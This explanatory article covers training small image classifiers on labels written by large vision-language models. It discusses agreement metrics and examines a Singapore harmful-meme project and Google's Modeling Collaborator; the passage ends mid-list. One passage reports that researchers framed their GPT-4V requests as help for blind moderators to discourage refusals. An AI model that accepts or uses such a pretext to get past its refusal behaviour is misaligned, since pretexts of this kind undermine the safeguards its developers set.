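# Training a small image classifier on labels from a large vision-language model, and how far those labels can be trusted

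## How a large model's labels train a small classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into preset categories, such as harmful and harmless. Training one used to require thousands of pictures that people had sorted by hand. Since late 2023, many developers have instead had a vision-language model sort the pictures, then trained the small classifier on its answers. A vision-language model is a much larger program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The large model is called the teacher, the small one is the student, and the category the teacher gives an image is its label. In one project in Singapore, OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early and widely used vision-language model, labelled 112,277 memes.

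*LEViL* (2026), a paper on learning from video, explains that CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions. CLIP could score how well each of several captions fit a photograph, but like other early vision-language models, it could not write text. Later models join an image encoder to a large language model. *ShareGPT4V* (2023) describes a small one, whose encoder turns a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 tokens, the units in which a language model handles its input. A connecting network converts those tokens into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the reply.

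To label an image, the user sends it to the large model with a written definition of each category and asks the model to choose one. Much of the appeal is that the model needs no training examples for the task. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4V explaining memes, reading text inside photographs and working in several languages. They chose those examples by hand and warned that some complex cases worked only with specially designed prompts, so the examples show the model's range but don't measure its error rate.

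### Written labels and output probabilities

The terms "teacher" and "student" come from an older technique called distillation. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the technique to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a compact model to match the predictions of a large group of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), introduced the form that most people now call distillation.

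Their method uses more than the teacher's final answer. A classifier computes a raw score z for every category and converts the scores into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a BMW the scores 6 for car, 2 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. (The objects are Hinton and colleagues' example; the scores are invented.) At T = 1 the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.1%. At T = 4 they are about 65%, 24% and 11%. A student trained to reproduce the second set learns that the teacher treats a car as more similar to a garbage truck than to a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "car" alone.

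The extra information can greatly improve a small model's accuracy. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed some information about what a 3 looks like.

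Students trained on written labels get none of this information. A meme that the teacher would rate 51% likely to be harmful gets the same label as one it would rate 99%, and the student never learns a category that doesn't appear among the labels. *GenRecal* (2025), on shrinking vision-language models, distinguishes training on text that the large model wrote from copying its internal scores and features. Copying requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling answers over the internet do not usually give. Some services, however, return the probabilities of the most likely next words. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) uses these where they are available. It asks a teacher to rate the similarity of two images with one digit, then averages the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities,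 instead of keeping only the top one.

Written labels have the advantage that the teacher and the student can be entirely different kinds of program, and that a person can read a label and dispute it. The term "distillation" now also includes training on written labels. For example, in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) trained their students only on labels written by GPT-4.

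### The sequence and the reasons for it

The work runs in much the same order whatever the subject:

1. Define the categories in writing.
2. Have the teacher label the training images according to that definition.
3. Check a sample of its labels against human reference labels, usually the majority view of several people.
4. Train the student on the teacher's labels.
5. Test the student on new images that people have labelled.

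Pangakis and Wolken trained small text classifiers on GPT-4's labels for 14 tasks from published social science. For each task, they checked GPT-4 against human labels on 250 texts, had it label 1,000 more for training, and tested the classifiers on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that sorted photographs of retired data-centre hardware into 24 classes. Qwen3.5, which anyone can download and run, labelled the training images using written definitions of the classes. Eight people labelled a test set of nearly 10,000 images.

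The first three steps usually form a loop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts label a few examples, GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels, and the experts study the mismatches. They can ask the model for its reasoning, reword ambiguous parts of the policy, and repeat the process. The last step, which is optional, is to train "a much smaller model" on the results to handle large volumes of content.

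The first reason people give for training on a large model's labels is cost. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) put the price of labelling one film-review sentence at as little as $0.002 with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, compared with $0.11 on a crowd-work platform. A student trained on $1.10 of GPT-3 labels did as well as one trained on $27.50 of human labels. The saving held for small budgets, but human labels gave the better student when money was ample.

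Teachers have become cheaper since 2023, when OpenAI charged $0.00765 to read one image of 1080 by 1080 pixels, or $765 for 100,000, before counting any text. Ghiasvand and colleagues estimate from list prices that 44,450 similarity judgements, each on a pair of images, would cost $28 to $63 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3 to $8 with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Their estimates assume one-digit replies, and a job with long instructions or written reasons would cost more. For a one-off archive of modest size, it may now be simplest to have the teacher label everything and not train a student. A student is most useful when millions of images keep arriving, because its training is paid for only once. Ghiasvand and colleagues' students trained in about one to three hours on one graphics card.

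Speed is another reason to use a small classifier. Ghiasvand and colleagues collected provider figures for six teachers, whose median delay before a reply ranged from 0.75 to 3.58 seconds. The student in *Cost-Aware Vision-Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (2026), built for cameras on a factory floor, takes about 18 milliseconds an image. It also handles at least 72% of its inputs without an internet connection and forwards only the ambiguous ones to a large model. An organisation that is not allowed to send users' pictures to an outside company has a further reason to run its own classifier. A teacher it can download also solves part of that problem, and Lobandi and colleagues ran theirs on a single graphics processor.

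Often there are also too few human labels to train on. BERT, a small language model that Pangakis and Wolken used as a student, reached a median F1 of 0.34 after training on 250 human labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right.) It reached 0.59 after training on 1,000 GPT-4 labels and 0.62 after training on 1,000 human labels. These results suggest that a team with only 250 human labels would do better to use them to check the teacher than to train the student. Model labels also reduce the strain on people who would otherwise have to look at all the offensive material, which OpenAI lists among its reasons for using them.

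### From GPT-3 to the present teachers

Large models labelled text before they labelled images. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to label text in 2021, and OpenAI's moderation procedure followed in August 2023. In September 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) system card* (2023) announced a version of GPT-4 that could analyse images supplied by users. In November 2023, as InfoQ (2023) reported, OpenAI let developers send images to GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface. A short script could then label thousands of images.

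The ShareGPT4V dataset, also from November 2023, contains 100,000 image descriptions written by GPT-4V. According to *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026), it also contains 1.2 million written by a captioning model trained on that first set. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, compared GPT-4V's judgements with people's. When GPT-4V was asked which of two captions better suited a picture, its choice matched people's 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the method. When it was asked which of two generated pictures better suited a prompt, its choice matched theirs 51% to 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. The samples were small, at 100 and 70 items, but sample size alone doesn't explain such a large gap between the two tasks.

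The practice has since spread well beyond captions. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) uses vision-language models to label erosion channels in farmland, then trains a student with a method that allows for noise in the labels. For *GuardPaint* (2026), Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues used InternVL-3.5, a downloadable model, to label 82,000 images as safe, nudity or violence. Ghiasvand and colleagues' six teachers are fairly representative of the current options: GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi-K3, two sizes of Qwen and Google's Gemma 4. Large models also still label text. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 104,976 labels to train a citation classifier for *MUSES* (2026), a system that searches scientific literature.

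### Accuracy, kappa and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of images on which a model gives the same label as the reference. When the reference is another labeller that isn't assumed to be right, this share is called agreement. Both can be misleadingly high when one category is rare. For example, suppose people flag 100 of 1,000 images as harmful. The teacher also flags 100, and 60 of the images are the same.

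| | People flag | People do not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Teacher does not flag | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Teacher and people agree on 60 + 860 images, or 92%. But two labellers who each flagged a tenth of the images at random would agree on most of them too: on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% as harmful and on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% as harmless, 82% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

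kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The teacher missed 40 of the 100 images that people flagged. A teacher that flagged no images would still agree with people on 90% of the set, but its kappa would be 0.

Published results show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a model trained on labels from Google's Gemini. Across five kinds of judgement, Gemini matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, but kappa ranged from 0.385 to 0.720. Lobandi and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on only 74.0% of images but reached a kappa of 0.72. With 24 classes of hardware and a "none" option, chance agreement works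 out to roughly 7%, so chance accounts for little of their agreement.

Kappa also depends on how the answers are divided into labels. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), Claude Opus 5 labelled machine-generated pictures, and its kappa against people was 0.58 with four labels and 0.70 with two. The most useful comparison for a model's kappa is the kappa between two people doing the same task. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports 0.71 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.76 for Qwen3-VL against people, and 0.85 between the people themselves, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some images.

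None of these numbers separates missed cases from false alarms. Recall is the share of truly harmful images that a model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Both are 60% in the invented example, but in practice they often differ. The MUSES classifier had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.63 on human-labelled text, so it missed few cases, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. Pangakis and Wolken found that students trained on GPT-4's labels also tended to over-flag, while those trained on human labels tended to under-flag.

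The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful image above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires numerical scores, so it suits student models better than teacher models that reply with a word. It measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine the cut-off above which an image counts as harmful. A classifier with a high AUROC can still flag more harmless images than harmful ones if harmful images are rare enough.

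### Three comparisons

A score also depends on which two sets of labels it compares. Papers use "accuracy" for how often the teacher's labels match human labels, how often the student's match the teacher's, and how often the student's match human labels. Only the last measures how well the finished classifier does its job.

Lobandi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, the teacher, gave the human label on 66.2% of their test images, and the five students they trained in full gave it on 63.5% to 65.0% of the same images. The annotators saw class suggestions from the labelling models before they answered, which probably drew their answers towards the teacher's and raised these figures. The researchers also deliberately added images on which those models had disagreed with each other or with the image's source, which lowers the figures.

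Dhoot and colleagues report 88% accuracy for their small safety model. They had InternVL-3.5 relabel the whole collection before splitting it into training and test images, so the 88% appears to measure how closely the small model reproduces InternVL-3.5's labels, not how often those labels are right about nudity or violence. They chose InternVL-3.5 over four other models by a qualitative comparison.

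A student classifier's agreement with its teacher model and the teacher's agreement with people do not determine how often the student agrees with people. Suppose there are only two possible labels, the teacher agrees with people on 90% of images, and the student agrees with the teacher on 90%. The student agrees with people on every image if it differs from the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, but on only 80% if it differs only where the teacher is right. Wang and colleagues found students that outperformed GPT-3, their teacher, while Pangakis and Wolken warn that a student will not correct its teacher's bias. Both can be true because training tends to average out random errors, which do not depend on what the image shows, and to preserve systematic ones, which recur on one kind of image.

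As Lobandi and colleagues trained a student on more and more of Qwen3.5's labels, its accuracy measured against human labels stopped improving after about a quarter of the data, but its score against model-made labels kept rising.

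## A full example: 112,277 memes labelled by GPT-4V for Singapore

In January 2024, AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, opened a ten-week contest called the *Online Safety Prize Challenge (Low-Resource Detection of Harmful Memes with Social Bias)*. Teams had to build software that could tell harmful memes from harmless ones. AI Singapore supplied no training images, so each team had to find or make its own.

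One contest entry grew into the 112,277-meme project, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe from the choice of images to the final scores. The six authors, most of them independent researchers, finished the project between July and October 2024, after the contest had closed. They followed the usual sequence until the last step, where they tested the students on images that GPT-4V, the teacher, had also labelled.

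### The memes

The team combined 32 collections of memes. Thirteen came from Singapore: eleven Instagram accounts, a Facebook page and the r/Singapore forum on Reddit. These supplied 30,816 memes, or 27% of the total. Three in five of those came from one Instagram account, @sgagsg. The other 19 collections were existing datasets, mostly of English-language memes. The largest was Meta's Hateful Memes Challenge, with 12,139 usable images. The team included general memes so that the student models would learn how a meme's words, picture and layout combine to give it meaning.

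Many of the Singapore memes make no sense without local knowledge. One describes a meeting between "the NEX YP" and "the JCUBE YP". NEX and JCUBE are shopping malls, and "YP" is slang that often refers to ethnic Chinese gangsters, so the joke stereotypes two districts as full of them. Another mocks elderly delivery workers who ride electric wheelchairs on pavements where the law bans scooters.

The team tried to supply some of this knowledge by using a Wikipedia list of Singapore abbreviations to replace each abbreviation with its full form. They also made 715 training examples from Wikipedia articles about recent events in Singapore and the pages linked from them. These examples included pictures of politicians, company logos and public transport.

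The team set aside all 2,897 memes from four of the Instagram accounts for the test, which left 109,380 for training. Holding back whole accounts prevents a student model from scoring well by recognising an account's habits. The team chose the four accounts for their variety, but two, with 1,918 of the memes, mainly post about education, so the test leans towards jokes about schools. The team also identified duplicates by filename, so a meme that two accounts had posted under different filenames could appear in both the training and test sets.

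### The definition and the instructions

The team took their definition of harm from AI Singapore. A meme is harmful if it shows social bias in any of eight categories: race, religion, sexual orientation, nationality, social class, age, gender, and illness or disability. Violence and pornography do not count. Some categories are broad. Social class, for example, covers any meme that "highlights or ridicules class struggles and socio-economic disparities", which could include jokes that attack inequality as well as jokes that sneer at the poor.

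Cao, Wu and colleagues sent each image to GPT-4V with this definition and asked for four things:

- a short description of the meme
- the groups it targets, from a list of nine, such as foreigners, the elderly or women
- the methods of attack
- "Yes" or "No" to whether it is harmful

The team wanted replies in JSON, a format that other programs can read. GPT-4V could not yet guarantee valid JSON, so they had GPT-4 repair the broken replies. To discourage refusals, they told GPT-4V that it was helping blind content moderators and opened each request with "I cannot see this picture." OpenAI's content filter still rejected a few images. The team's notes on the existing datasets list 27, 21 of them from one collection of Reddit memes.

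About 48,000 of the images came from several existing datasets that people had already labelled, and the team included those labels in its requests to GPT-4V as hints. If people had rated a meme harmful, the request gave that rating and asked GPT-4V to describe the meme and explain why it was harmful. The request also included the targets, the method of attack or a written reason if the dataset listed them. GPT-4V therefore did not judge these images independently, and its explanations are weak evidence of how it would have judged them without the labels.

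The older labels were also based on different criteria, so "harmful" in the training data does not always match AI Singapore's definition. Annotators of HarMeme, a dataset about US politics and COVID-19, had used three grades, and the team counted "partially harmful" as harmful. In a dataset about misogyny, the team counted a meme as offensive if experts had marked it as misogynistic, aggressive or ironic. The team marked all 6,375 memes in another dataset as harmless because its creators had already removed the offensive ones. However, it withheld the existing labels for a set of Tamil memes from India, where standards of harm may differ from Singapore's.

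The labelling used about 130 million tokens and cost about US$1,900, or roughly 1,160 tokens and 1.7 cents an image. The cost per image was a little over twice what OpenAI then charged to read a 1080 by 1080 pixel image alone. The instructions and GPT-4V's written replies would account for most of the difference.

The team put far less effort into checking the labels. They looked at a random 0.1% of the roughly 66,000 images that had no earlier human labels, which is about 66 images, perhaps 30 of them from Singapore sources. They state that they verified GPT-4V's consistency and general accuracy, but do not report how many labels in the sample were wrong. A sample that small could easily miss an error confined to one kind of meme.

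They did more with the Hateful Memes images, comparing GPT-4V's answers with the human labels, correcting some disagreements by hand, and using a rule of thumb for the ambiguous cases. They do not report how often the two disagreed. That figure would have been useful, although it would have been measured on Meta's images, which reflect Western culture, and probably with requests that contained hints.

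### The two students

The team trained two students, LLaVA-NeXT 7B as a baseline and Qwen2-VL 7B as a newer and stronger alternative. Both are vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters, so they are small only in comparison with GPT-4V.

Retraining all 7 billion parameters would have needed more computing power than the team had. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains small matrices added beside them. If W is one of the model's original matrices, the trained model uses

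W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are the added matrices, r is their rank, which sets their size, and α is a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The team set r to 128, so B would have 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and A would have 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 1 million numbers, a sixteenth as many as W.

For Qwen2-VL, the team also tried four variants of LoRA. The most important for the results is rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA), which divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With the team's settings, this raises the multiplier on the added matrices from 2 to about 22.6.

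Training took 11 hours on seven graphics cards for LLaVA-NeXT, and 5 hours on four cards of a different type for Qwen2-VL. The students learned to write a description, name the victim groups and methods of attack, and then answer "Yes" or "No". The team calculated AUROC from each student's scores for those two words.

They tested each student alone and then with two extra steps. In the first, OCR software extracts the meme's text and identifies the script as Latin, Chinese or Tamil. A translation model then converts any non-English text into English, and the student receives the result along with the image. These steps are meant to help a student that is poor at recognising text in images or at processing Malay, Chinese or Tamil.

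### The scores

The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC on the 2,897 test memes, with standard LoRA and all the training data.

| Student | Untrained, alone | Trained, alone | Trained, with OCR and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 33.16%, 0.561 | 72.59%, 0.735 | 80.64%, 0.798 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 69.66%, 0.638 | 80.39%, 0.787 | 80.15%, 0.786 |

Part of LLaVA-NeXT's rise in accuracy from 33% to 73% came from learning to give a valid answer rather than from understanding memes better. The untrained model often repeated gibberish or answered in the wrong format. When the team gave untrained LLaVA-NeXT the OCR and translation steps and let it retry its failed replies, its accuracy rose from 42% to 65%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.651 to 0.658. The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.735 with training is probably a better measure of what the model learned about harm.

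OCR and translation added another 8 percentage points to the trained LLaVA-NeXT but did not improve the trained Qwen2-VL, which was already good at reading text in images. Cao, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend running Qwen2-VL alone, which also saves computing time.

Their abstract reports an accuracy of 80.62% and an AUROC of 0.8192. The accuracy figure does not appear in their results tables, where the highest is 80.64%. The two figures also don't describe one classifier, since Qwen2-VL trained with rsLoRA reached the AUROC of 0.8192 but had an accuracy of 80.43%. The lead author published this version of Qwen2-VL on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two systems share the top accuracy: LLaVA-NeXT with OCR and translation, and Qwen2-VL alone with a LoRA variant called LoRA+. When LLaVA-NeXT could retry failed replies, its AUROC also matched that of Qwen2-VL with LoRA+, at 0.7991,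 which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

These small differences don't matter much. The team report 34 sets of results on the same 2,897 memes, so the best of them probably slightly overstates real performance.

A more important comparison is between students trained with and without Singapore memes. The team trained Qwen2-VL on the general memes alone, then with the Singapore memes added, then with the Wikipedia material as well.

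| Training data for Qwen2-VL | Alone | With OCR and translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.66%, 0.638 | 69.69%, 0.644 |
| General memes | 79.19%, 0.758 | 79.50%, 0.775 |
| General and Singapore memes | 79.67%, 0.772 | 79.12%, 0.775 |
| Both, plus Wikipedia | 80.39%, 0.787 | 80.15%, 0.786 |

Cao, Wu and colleagues write that the Singapore memes significantly increased accuracy when the student ran alone, but the increase was only 0.48 percentage points, or 14 memes out of 2,897. With OCR and translation, the student trained with Singapore memes got 11 fewer right than the one trained without them. When the program could also retry failed replies, it got 7 more right, and its AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.793. The team report only one training run for each set of data, so changes of this size could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from the general memes, which had no particular connection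 to Singapore. After training on those, Qwen2-VL got about 276 more memes right when it ran alone.

The 80% accuracy is also hard to judge, because the team do not report what share of the test memes GPT-4V labelled harmful. If it were 20%, answering "No" every time would also score 80%. The team use AUROC as their main measure because the labels are, in their word, "unbalanced". The student's AUROC of 0.8192 shows that it learned to rank memes far better than chance.

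### GPT-4V's labels in the test

The team collected the Singapore memes without labels, and GPT-4V labelled all of them, including the test set. The 80.64% is therefore the share of test memes on which the student gave the same answer as GPT-4V. Cao, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation depends on the model that labelled the data, and that a test set labelled by human experts would be more reliable.

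If GPT-4V did not recognise the slang "YP" and labelled the meme about the two malls harmless, a student would be marked correct only if it made the same mistake. Adding Singapore memes to the training data could then raise the student's score by training it to repeat GPT-4V's errors on local slang. So comparing the training sets cannot show whether the local memes taught the student anything about Singapore.

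The team were surprised that OCR and translation did not help Qwen2-VL, and they offer three possible explanations. GPT-4V was already dated, so Qwen2-VL may sometimes have been right where the label was wrong. Qwen2-VL may also have read the text well enough already, or a model with 7 billion parameters may be able to learn only so much. The near-identical scores with and without the extra steps fit all three explanations. The best runs disagreed with GPT-4V on about 560 test memes. Several people could have judged these in a few days, but the team do not report doing so.

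They were more optimistic about bias, expecting OpenAI's content filters and safety training to keep biased labels to a minimum. But those measures mainly control what GPT-4V will write, and a model that avoids offensive language can still misread a Singaporean joke. The team also warn that as new models improve, training one on GPT-4V's old labels could eventually make it worse.

### The contest's leading system

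AI Singapore's contest had a test set that the entrants did not make. The system that led its public leaderboard, described in *OSPC* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also learned from GPT-4V. The paper's lead author, Jingtao Cao, is not the Cao Yuxuan who led the larger project.

Their student was Qwen1.5-14B, a language model that takes only text, so one program captioned each meme and two OCR programs extracted its text. A translation model translated any Tamil text into English. Qwen then received the caption, the extracted text and AI Singapore's eight headings, and answered "Yes" or "No". The researchers converted its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability of harm with the same temperature formula that distillation uses.

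In this design, Qwen could judge only what the caption mentioned. Some captions were too simple, and others failed to identify historical figures, which led Qwen to wrong answers.

The researchers had GPT-4V label the images in Meta's Hateful Memes dataset and give a reason for each label, then trained Qwen to produce both. Qwen's training on harm therefore used none of the Singapore memes that Cao, Wu and colleagues later collected. The researchers hoped that what Qwen learned from English memes would carry over to other languages and cultures, but they lacked the data to check.

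The system scored an AUROC of 0.7749 and an accuracy of 70.87% on AI Singapore's test. Two older image-and-text models, FLAVA and VisualBERT, had AUROCs of about 0.57 and 0.56. Cao, Zhang and colleagues do not report a score for their system without GPT-4V's labels, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

Other entries faced the same test, which allows a rough comparison. Grönquist (2024), in *OSPC*, used no teacher's labels and reached an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 69% with a large vision-language model compressed to fit the contest's hardware. That entry asked the model for the probability of harm as a single digit and took a weighted average of the possible digits, as Ghiasvand and colleagues later did for similarity ratings. The leading system's AUROC was only about 0.015 higher. Cai (2024), in *OSPC*, whose entry scored above 0.74, found that training on synthetic data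 raised AUROC by 0.076 to 0.106. Synthetic data can evidently help a great deal, but a good model with careful prompting came close to first place without labelled examples.

AI Singapore did not say who labelled the contest's test memes when it announced the contest, and neither Cao, Zhang and colleagues nor Grönquist identify the labellers. The test labels were independent of those used to train the leading student, unless the organisers also used GPT-4V. If people labelled the memes, they may have found it difficult. Grönquist points to an earlier dataset of Singapore memes in which three annotators judged each meme and often interpreted it differently, despite sharing a cultural background.

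The gap between the leading system's 70.87% and the later project's 80.64% can't be attributed to progress, or to the later project's use of GPT-4V's labels in its test, because almost everything differs between the two. The later students could see the images, while Qwen1.5-14B read captions. They trained on 109,380 memes, about a quarter of them from Singapore, while Qwen1.5-14B trained on Meta's images. The contest also allowed at most five seconds a meme on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Most importantly, the test memes were different, and the share of harmful ones in each set may have been too. A direct comparison would need both systems to label the same memes, but Cao, Wu and colleagues report no score for their students on AI Singapore's test.

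## Choosing the labelling model and writing its instructions

The Singapore team took their definition of harm from AI Singapore. Most teams have to write their own, then choose a labelling model and decide how to prompt it. A mistake at this stage can affect every label.

If a prompt asks about a category without defining it, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Modeling Collaborator*, Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024) gave PaLI-X, one of Google's vision-language models, a photograph of a tuna salad. The answer was no when they asked whether the tuna was gourmet and requested a justification, but yes when they asked whether this could be an image of gourmet tuna. When they added "Are you sure?", the answer was that this was hard to say without tasting the dish.

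Their written definition is more specific. It includes photos of fancy dishes that contain tuna, such as sushi, sashimi and seared tuna, and excludes canned tuna, tuna sandwiches and photos of the fish itself. Another food critic might want to include the sandwiches, but the definition gives the teacher an explicit rule for them.

Exclusions are most useful for near misses. The definition of "stop sign" includes one held by a construction worker and excludes one printed on an advertising banner, even in traffic. It also gives the purpose, to tell a self-driving car when to stop, which helps with cases that nobody thought to list. The definition of hateful memes is only "Memes that are harmful, racist, or sexist", which leaves unclear whether the teacher should flag a meme that repeats a racist remark to mock it.

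A teacher can also mistake an exclusion for a requirement. Toubal and colleagues' system rejected a plate of stuffed tomatoes, a gourmet dish made with tuna, because it was "not a photo of the fish tuna itself". The definition had ruled out photos of the fish. The researchers also found that long, complex descriptions of simple things such as cats and dogs could produce worse labels than a direct question.

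### Several simple questions in place of one

The system, also called Modeling Collaborator, splits a difficult judgement into easier ones. It uses PaLI-X to look at the image and PaLM 2, a text-only Google language model, to reason about the answers.

1. The user names the concept and describes it. If the user gives no description, PaLM 2 drafts one for the user to edit.
2. PaLM 2 lists the features that matter, breaks them into simpler ones and writes questions such as "is the food tuna".
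3. PaLI-X answers each question about the image, usually with yes or no. A second version of PaLI-X can also write a detailed caption.
4. PaLM 2 reads these replies and gives a label with a reason.

The instructions for the last step give PaLM 2 two rules to apply in order. If the image has any excluded feature, the label is negative. Otherwise, the label is positive only if the image has every required feature.

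Rules like these make a labeller strict. Suppose a concept has five required features and PaLI-X judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. An image that has all five features passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and an image that lacks one passes about 4% of the time. The system should therefore raise fewer false alarms than a single question would, but miss more true cases.

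The results mostly follow that pattern. The table gives precision, recall and F1. In the first two rows, these are measured against the labels of the person who defined each concept.

| Concepts | One direct question to PaLI-X | Modeling Collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Seven easy | 0.69, 0.93, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.87, 0.82 |
| Seven hard | 0.53, 0.90, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.68 |
| Hateful memes | 0.66, 0.42, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.77, 0.66 |

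"Hard" concepts are only those on which CLIP did badly, although Toubal and colleagues describe all 15 concepts as subjective. The hard group includes stop signs, and the easy group includes pie charts, which are barely subjective. F1 rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on the 14 everyday concepts. Precision on the hard concepts changed much more, which would matter to anyone for whom false alarms are a serious problem.

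The memes appear to show the biggest gain, but I would not put much weight on it.

The reported figures imply that about half of the test memes were hateful, so a labeller that flagged every meme as hateful would also score about 0.66. Accuracy was 61% with either method, so splitting the question changed the balance between misses and false alarms but did not increase the number of memes labelled correctly.

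The full procedure also wasn't always the best one. Toubal and colleagues made six versions of it and picked one for each concept using 100 images labelled by the person who defined that concept. For four of the 14 concepts, including gourmet tuna, the winning version scored the same as the direct question. For all 14, the winning version wrote its questions straight from the description instead of from a list of features. It also left out separate questions about exclusions, which had sometimes made the system reject too much. The results therefore support asking several simple questions more than the elaborate procedure for writing them.

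A sample of 100 images is also small for comparing versions. If a labeller is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 100 images is 4 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### The student trained on these labels

PaLM 2 writes search phrases such as "tuna tartare", and others meant to find images that almost fit the category. The system uses these phrases to search for training images in LAION, a public collection of images from the web. The teacher then labels the images the search returns.

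The student is a very small network of three layers, with 128 units in each. CLIP, or a similar model called ALIGN, first converts each image into a list of numbers, which the student turns into a yes or no. Training adjusts only the student and leaves CLIP or ALIGN frozen. The student then scores a large pool of unlabelled images, and the system tries to select ones the student is likely to get wrong. The teacher labels these, and the student retrains on all the images labelled so far. This process, called active learning, runs for several rounds.

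People label only the 100 images used to choose a version. Agile Modeling, an earlier method from Google, needed about 2,000 labels per concept, which took the user 30 minutes on average. Labelling only 100 images therefore saves less than half an hour per concept, which matters mainly to someone who needs many classifiers.

Toubal and colleagues compared student models trained on labels from different sources. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise a classifier's precision as a lower cut-off lets it find more of the true cases. A perfect score is 1.

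| Source of the training labels | Images per concept | Easy | Hard | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who defined the concept | about 600 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Crowd workers | about 600 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Crowd workers | about 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| PaLI-X, one direct question | about 3,000 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Modeling Collaborator | about 3,000 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

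Five times as many crowd labels did not improve the average score, and the score fell on the hard concepts. The crowd workers had a description and examples, but they may still have applied a slightly different concept from the one its owner had in mind, which more labels would not correct.

Modeling Collaborator beat the larger set of crowd labels by 0.06 on the hard concepts and lost by 0.04 on the easy ones. Nearly all of its lead came from two concepts, gourmet tuna and pointing hands. Students trained on PaLI-X's direct answers did equally well on both. These results therefore support using machine labels over crowd labels more strongly than they support splitting the question.

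A student may also not learn much from good labels if its image embeddings barely capture the distinction those labels make. The teacher could usually distinguish a real stop sign from a drawing of one, but the student had difficulty learning the difference because CLIP's embeddings mostly capture the general concept of a stop sign.

On hateful memes, the student trained on 7,000 machine labels had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.48 for a similar network trained on 8,500 human labels. However, the student's accuracy was only 52%, compared with 60% for the other network and about 50% for guessing. Toubal and colleagues acknowledge that performance on this task was low.

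PaLM 2 and PaLI-X are old models. Current teacher models can examine an image and reason about it in one step, so these scores are a poor guide to how well they would perform.

### A cascade of questions for Claude Opus 5

Simple questions can still help a much newer model. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* is about image generators that draw things a prompt mentions but does not call for, which the researchers call over-realization. Given the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", for example, a generator may add an actual tiger. The researchers wanted Claude Opus 5 to give each picture one of four labels:

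- disruptive: the tiger spoils the scene
- silent: the tiger slips in harmlessly, perhaps on the team's badge
- integrated: the tiger appears in a way that suits the prompt, such as a shape looming behind the coach on a poster
- withheld: no tiger appears

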